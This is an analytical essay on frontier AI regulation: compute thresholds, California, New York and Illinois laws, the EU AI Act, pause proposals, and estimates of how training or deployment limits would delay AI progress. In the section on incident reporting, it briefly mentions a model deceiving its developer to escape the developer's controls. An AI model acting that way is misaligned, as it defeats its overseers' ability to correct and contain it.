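Suppose a model must get ten steps right to carry out a break-in. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it will succeed in about 3% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 35% of attempts, and at 97% it succeeds in 74%. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the ability to break in, and a threshold set by computing power could fall before or after that jump. Capability also depends on the quality of the training data, the tools a deployer connects, and how long the model can work on a problem, none of which is measured by a count of training operations.

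These are good objections to treating computing power as a measure of danger, but they are weaker against using it as a filter, the role Heim and Koessler give it in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, before anyone can measure the model's capability, and regulators can then concentrate on the few models above the threshold. If a model's abilities are hard to foresee, that is also a reason to test every very large model. The filter misses dangerous models below the threshold, and there will probably be more of those as training becomes more efficient.

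### What legislatures enacted

Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and replaced the cost test with a test of the developer's revenue. It still takes no account of where deployers use a model. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the compulsory audits and the attorney general's claim for damages. Newsom had received expert advice in the meantime and may have changed his mind about thresholds, but the outcome suggests that he had objected more to the burden SB 1047 put on developers than to how it selected them.

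New York cut back its own law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The original would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version now in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains no such ban. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act doesn't settle who is to blame for a disaster, because it preserves a developer's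 right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible.

Illinois adopted one of the requirements that California had dropped, a yearly audit by a third party with no financial interest in the developer. The requirement is in SB 315, enacted as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that the state House passed it unanimously. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required audits, so audits were probably not the company's main objection in 2024.

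The European Union's AI Act regulates both models and uses, with separate duties for each. It uses the word "provider" for both a model's developer and a company that builds a complete AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants.

| Law | Target | Trigger | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers | Over 10^26 training operations, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
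| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Developers | Same as California | Same, but with reports within 72 hours and a filing with the state | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers | Same as California | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| EU AI Act, rules on models | Developers | Any general-purpose model, with heavier duties normally above 10^25 operations | Document the model and, for the largest, test it and reduce serious risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
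| EU AI Act, rules on high-risk systems | Builders and deployers of systems | Use in areas such as hiring, education, credit or policing | Builders must manage risks, and deployers must follow instructions and provide human oversight | Same as for models | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside regulated products |

The American penalties are small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face one, and smaller developers have some duties but no penalty for breaking them. Under the European rules, a company with yearly revenue of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that European officials can also demand access to a model and order its developer to reduce risks. They may not have enough staff to do so often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites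 a recommendation that the EU AI Office expand its staff for supervising these models to at least 160 by 2030.

Europe's rules on uses have fallen behind its rules on models. They were supposed to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them that summer. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), this was to make sure that the necessary standards and support were ready first. Regulating uses requires working out good practice in hiring, lending and every other area on the list, while regulating models involves far fewer companies. That extra work is a practical disadvantage of the approach Newsom recommended, though lobbying against the rules may also have contributed to the delay.

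The American laws define a reportable incident narrowly. Under SB 53, it generally has to involve death, injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face. SB 1047 would have covered any incident in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

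All three governors had signed these laws before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, Illinois's governor only ten days before. Legislators relied on forecasts and each other's bills when they chose to regulate developers, rather than responding to a disaster with an accepted cause. Anyone who wants a stricter law after the next disaster can still revive the parts of SB 1047 that these legislators discarded.

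### Proposals to forbid training

None of the laws in the table forbids a developer from training a more capable model, and SB 1047 would not have done so either. The wording of the New York and Illinois laws comes closest, because a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model there without first filing a disclosure statement. But the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not safety, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which would hurt the developer's sales but not stop it from training models.

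A developer can also bind itself, because all three states penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework. A promise in that framework to stop training until security improves would therefore be enforceable, though the developer could change the promise as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Proposals for a ban have come mostly from outside government. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed it, but developers did not pause. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists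 broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama. The four nonprofits that sued OpenAI and its rivals want a court to order something similar.

In late 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another nonprofit, drafted a more detailed proposal, an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The cap is a hundredth of California's threshold and would have ruled out DeepSeek's V3. It makes sense to people who think nobody knows how to control a much more capable model, because better testing and more careful deployers would not remove that danger.

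A cap becomes outdated just as a reporting threshold does, but with more at stake. If training efficiency kept improving at Ho and colleagues' rate, after four years 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 6.4 × 10^25 at the start, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research into more efficient training. The institute's draft therefore restricts such research as well as capping training, which would mean policing what scientists may study and publish. American politicians who want to slow AI development have focused on data centres, which are an easier target. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new ones, which would limit training without anyone having to count operations but would also limit every other use of AI.

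## How crackdowns on use, deployment or training would change the pace of AI

Developers make more capable models by using more computing power and finding algorithms that get more out of it. Both cost money, which comes from customers and investors. A rule slows progress only if it cuts off one of these inputs, so the rule that sounds strictest doesn't always cause the longest delay.

### What each kind of rule takes away

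Rules on who can use a model mostly exclude people who bring in little money. A bank will keep its subscription even if it has to prove its identity, and thieves were never an important market. Even Anthropic's much tighter restriction on Claude Mythos Preview lasted only nine weeks and left the company free to use the model itself. Access rules slowed pathogen research because they applied to the researchers. In AI they would mostly apply to customers, so they would probably slow research less.

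Deployment rules can cost AI companies far more, depending on what they forbid. A duty to have a person approve large payments would hardly reduce sales, and might raise them by reassuring cautious banks. A ban on agents in banks, hospitals and offices would remove much of the market that investors are paying for. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. According to the research group Epoch AI, rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic add compute faster than the rest of the world.

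These companies have also promised to spend money they have yet to earn. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or roughly $175 billion a year. The company expected to end 2025 with annualised revenue of a little over $20 billion, so it needed sales to grow very fast or investors who would wait a long time for returns. Google and Meta could absorb a deployment crackdown more easily, because advertising pays for many of their chips.

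Developers would lose feedback too, since customers find faults that tests miss and their conversations can become training data. But a deployment rule leaves developers free to use their models internally, and it could even speed up research for a while by freeing the computers that used to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 66% of its compute on making models more capable. If a ban on sales led the company to move the rest to research, its research compute would rise by half. Suppose the lost revenue then slowed the growth of its compute from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year. Its research compute would still take more than ten months to fall below the level it would have reached without the ban. This estimate is an upper limit, because a company with no sales would struggle to pay for electricity.

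Training rules limit compute directly, whether or not the developer can afford more.

### A rough calculation of the delays

Researchers often combine the two technical inputs into "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. Suppose also that some milestone, such as an agent that can run a long research project alone, needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. The wait is then

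log 1,000 ÷ log 12 ≈ 2.8 years

If identity checks cost a developer 5% of its revenue, and therefore 5% of its compute, it reaches the milestone about a week later. If a deployment crackdown slows the growth of compute to 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year and the developer reaches the milestone in 3.4 years.

If a training rule freezes compute for two years, algorithms still improve 9-fold in that time, so reaching the milestone takes a further 111-fold gain. If growth then resumes at the old rate, that takes another 1.9 years, for a total of 3.9. If compute instead jumps straight back to its old trend, the milestone arrives after 2.8 years, the same as without a freeze. If the freeze is permanent, only algorithms improve and the milestone takes 6.3 years.

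The deployment scenario involves a harsher crackdown than it seems to. After 2.8 years, a developer whose compute grows 4-fold a year has 47 times today's compute, while one whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year has 13 times. The crackdown therefore has to deprive the developer of nearly three-quarters of the compute it would otherwise have to delay the milestone by less than eight months.

Whether compute recovers quickly after a training freeze depends on whether the freeze also covers data centre construction. If companies can keep building data centres during the freeze, they could have 16 times today's compute by the time it ends. They would still need months to prepare a training run of that size, so some delay is likely. If construction stops too, recovery is much slower. A gigawatt data centre, among the largest so far, takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends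 in AI* (2026).

### Checking the growth rates

The figure for compute is slightly low. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a likely range of 4-fold to 6-fold. That pace may not last, because Epoch AI also estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips if training runs last longer or the leading companies take a bigger share of the chips, but both have limits. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI suggests that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. The slowdown in the deployment scenario might therefore happen without any crackdown.

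Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that fall between 3-fold and 4-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's error rate fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates roughly 16-fold to 60-fold. That range is for catching up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Developers catching up can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models, which the leader can't do, so even 16-fold is probably too high for the frontier. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change certain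 estimates by almost a factor of ten.

The table gives the years until the milestone under different assumptions. In the last row, algorithms improve only in step with compute.

| Yearly growth | No new rule | Compute growth slows to 2.5-fold | Two-year freeze, then the old rate | Permanent freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Compute 5-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
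| Compute 4-fold, algorithms 16-fold | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Compute 4-fold, algorithms 3-fold but tied to compute | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | Never |

A permanent freeze delays AI by less than a year in the third row and forever in the fourth. The effect of a training rule therefore depends mainly on whether algorithms keep improving when compute stops growing.

### Whether algorithms need more compute

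*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues that algorithmic progress depends on compute, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments that need it. The paper measures AI capability by time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate. In the paper's theory, effective compute determines the time horizon. Given the two steady trends, the theory implies that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

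They then applied the theory to OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. In the resulting projection, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete such tasks 80% of the time arrive seven years later than in a simple extrapolation. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

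The theory also predicts that, with algorithms held fixed, time horizon rises with compute in a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their training methods. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The gains flattened a little at the highest levels of compute. Allowing for that lengthened the forecast delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven, so the main forecasts may understate the delay. Adding human researchers as a second input made little difference, since halving compute growth then cut progress by about 45% instead of 50%.

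The weak point is the assumption that compute for experiments, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out from the outset what Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster on the same computers. The evidence is also thin because it covers only two model families. The data implies that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a margin of error of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

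Other research is mixed on whether limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many efficiency gains depend on scale, so frontier developers gain far more from new algorithms than small developers do. If so, limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations, estimates how many of them researchers could have developed under a compute cap, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

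Both could be right, because a researcher may discover a technique on a few chips whose benefit appears only in a huge training run. A permanent cap would block that benefit for good, but during a two-year pause researchers could save up such techniques and apply them all once it ended. That makes a sudden return to the earlier trend more plausible after a pause.

### Research that AI does itself

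The growth rates in the calculation also ignore that AI may speed up its own development. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, and none of the work was fully autonomous, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude estimate how much of each kind AI was doing. Claude's estimates of its own contribution are questionable, but using the same method in both months should at least show the direction of change.

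METR independently assessed Anthropic over 11 weeks between August and October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

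By contrast, Google's safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's own AI research and development, although AI had automated some parts of the work. The two companies may really differ, or they may be measuring different things. Either way, Google's result is a reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

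If METR's central estimate of twice the pace were right and that pace lasted, effective compute would grow 144-fold a year instead of 12-fold. With compute still growing 4-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve 36-fold. The milestone would arrive in 1.4 years, and a permanent freeze on training compute would delay it only to 1.9 years.

That pace would probably not continue under a freeze, however. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that each new improvement takes more work to find than the last, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates that AI must already be making Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive. A freeze would make it harder to train AI that is better at research, which continued acceleration requires.

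Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress if research compute stays the same, and 10 times if it also grows tenfold. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had strong reasons to expand its research compute as AI made its staff more productive, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This argument relies more on Anthropic's incentives than on its financial accounts. It matters to regulators because a limit on all research compute would restrict the thousands of smaller experiments that a cap on the size of a single training run leaves alone.

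So far, AI doesn't seem to speed up AI research enough for the process to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point rise on an index of AI capability would have to make research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They put the recent figure at about 9% and think it is rising. They also describe a slower loop in which AI raises economic output and the output pays for more chips. A deployment crackdown would weaken that loop but barely affect the research loop inside the company.

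This gap has led to proposals for limits on internal use. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would constrain companies most if AI is accelerating research, so sceptics who expect no such acceleration would lose little by accepting it.

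### Slowing research while keeping customers

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter that asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The simplest plan that AI Futures Project offered in response would require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which would stop frontier training without stopping sales. A looser version would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, most of it published, and leave 5% for making models more capable. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data, because otherwise sales would help them build the next model.

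In Dean and Larsen's example, the share for capability research would fall from 66% to 20%. If training compute fell in the same proportion and then grew at the old rate, the milestone would arrive about six months late. The real delay could well be longer, since the cut would also reduce the number of experiments.

Companies would accept a slowdown more readily if it protected their revenue, but they would keep spending that revenue on chips. AI Futures Project warns that a long international pause could leave so much compute unused for research that AI would advance very fast if the agreement broke down. A government that wants a lasting delay would have to restrict chip purchases as well, or lift the limits gradually.

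### What could change the ranking

Training rules cause the longest delays in the calculation, but only if they last. Each year of frozen compute delays the milestone by a little under seven months, because algorithms keep improving. A freeze of less than about 14 months therefore causes a shorter delay than the lasting deployment crackdown does, even if compute never catches up afterwards. Most pauses that companies have tried or proposed are shorter than that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. A one-month pause would delay the milestone by about two and a half weeks.

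The comparison also depends on how far away the milestone is. If it needed a million times today's effective compute instead of 1,000 times, a two-year freeze would still delay it by 1.1 years, while the deployment crackdown would delay it by 1.3 years. This is because a temporary freeze causes a fixed delay, but slower growth adds to the delay every year.

Enforcement may be the biggest difficulty. If secret or exempt training let compute double each year under a supposedly permanent freeze, the milestone would arrive after 3.9 years instead of 6.3. Better algorithms also make cheating easier, because the same model needs fewer chips each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that monitoring compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Limits on how companies divide their compute also need close inspection.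 Dean and Larsen concede that basic record-keeping would not withstand determined cheating, though they think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

Leading developers could still gain computing power during a freeze on new data centres, because they don't use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. If it started with an eighth, it could in principle grow 8-fold by outbidding everyone else for existing chips, which equals a year and a half of 4-fold annual growth. No developer could get all the chips in practice, but one with plenty of revenue could get many of them.

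Development could also continue abroad. AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because it would have no new American models to copy. If Chinese developers then advanced 12-fold a year, the world would reach the milestone after about 3.8 years, even if America never resumed training. Epoch AI similarly argues that companies with less compute can narrow the gap by copying rivals' methods or training on their models' output, but can overtake them only with their own innovations. A crackdown on deployment in one country would probably push less development abroad than a crackdown on training, since developers could still train models at home and sell them elsewhere.

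Liability is usually milder than a ban, but it could be severe enough to stop training. Suppose a developer expects a model to earn $10 billion in profit and sees a 1% chance that it will cause $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so a company that had to pay in full would not train the model. But a company worth only $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $5 billion and training the model is still profitable. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. One remedy is to make developers insure against the full damage before they train a model. If no insurer would sell the cover, this would amount to a ban on training.
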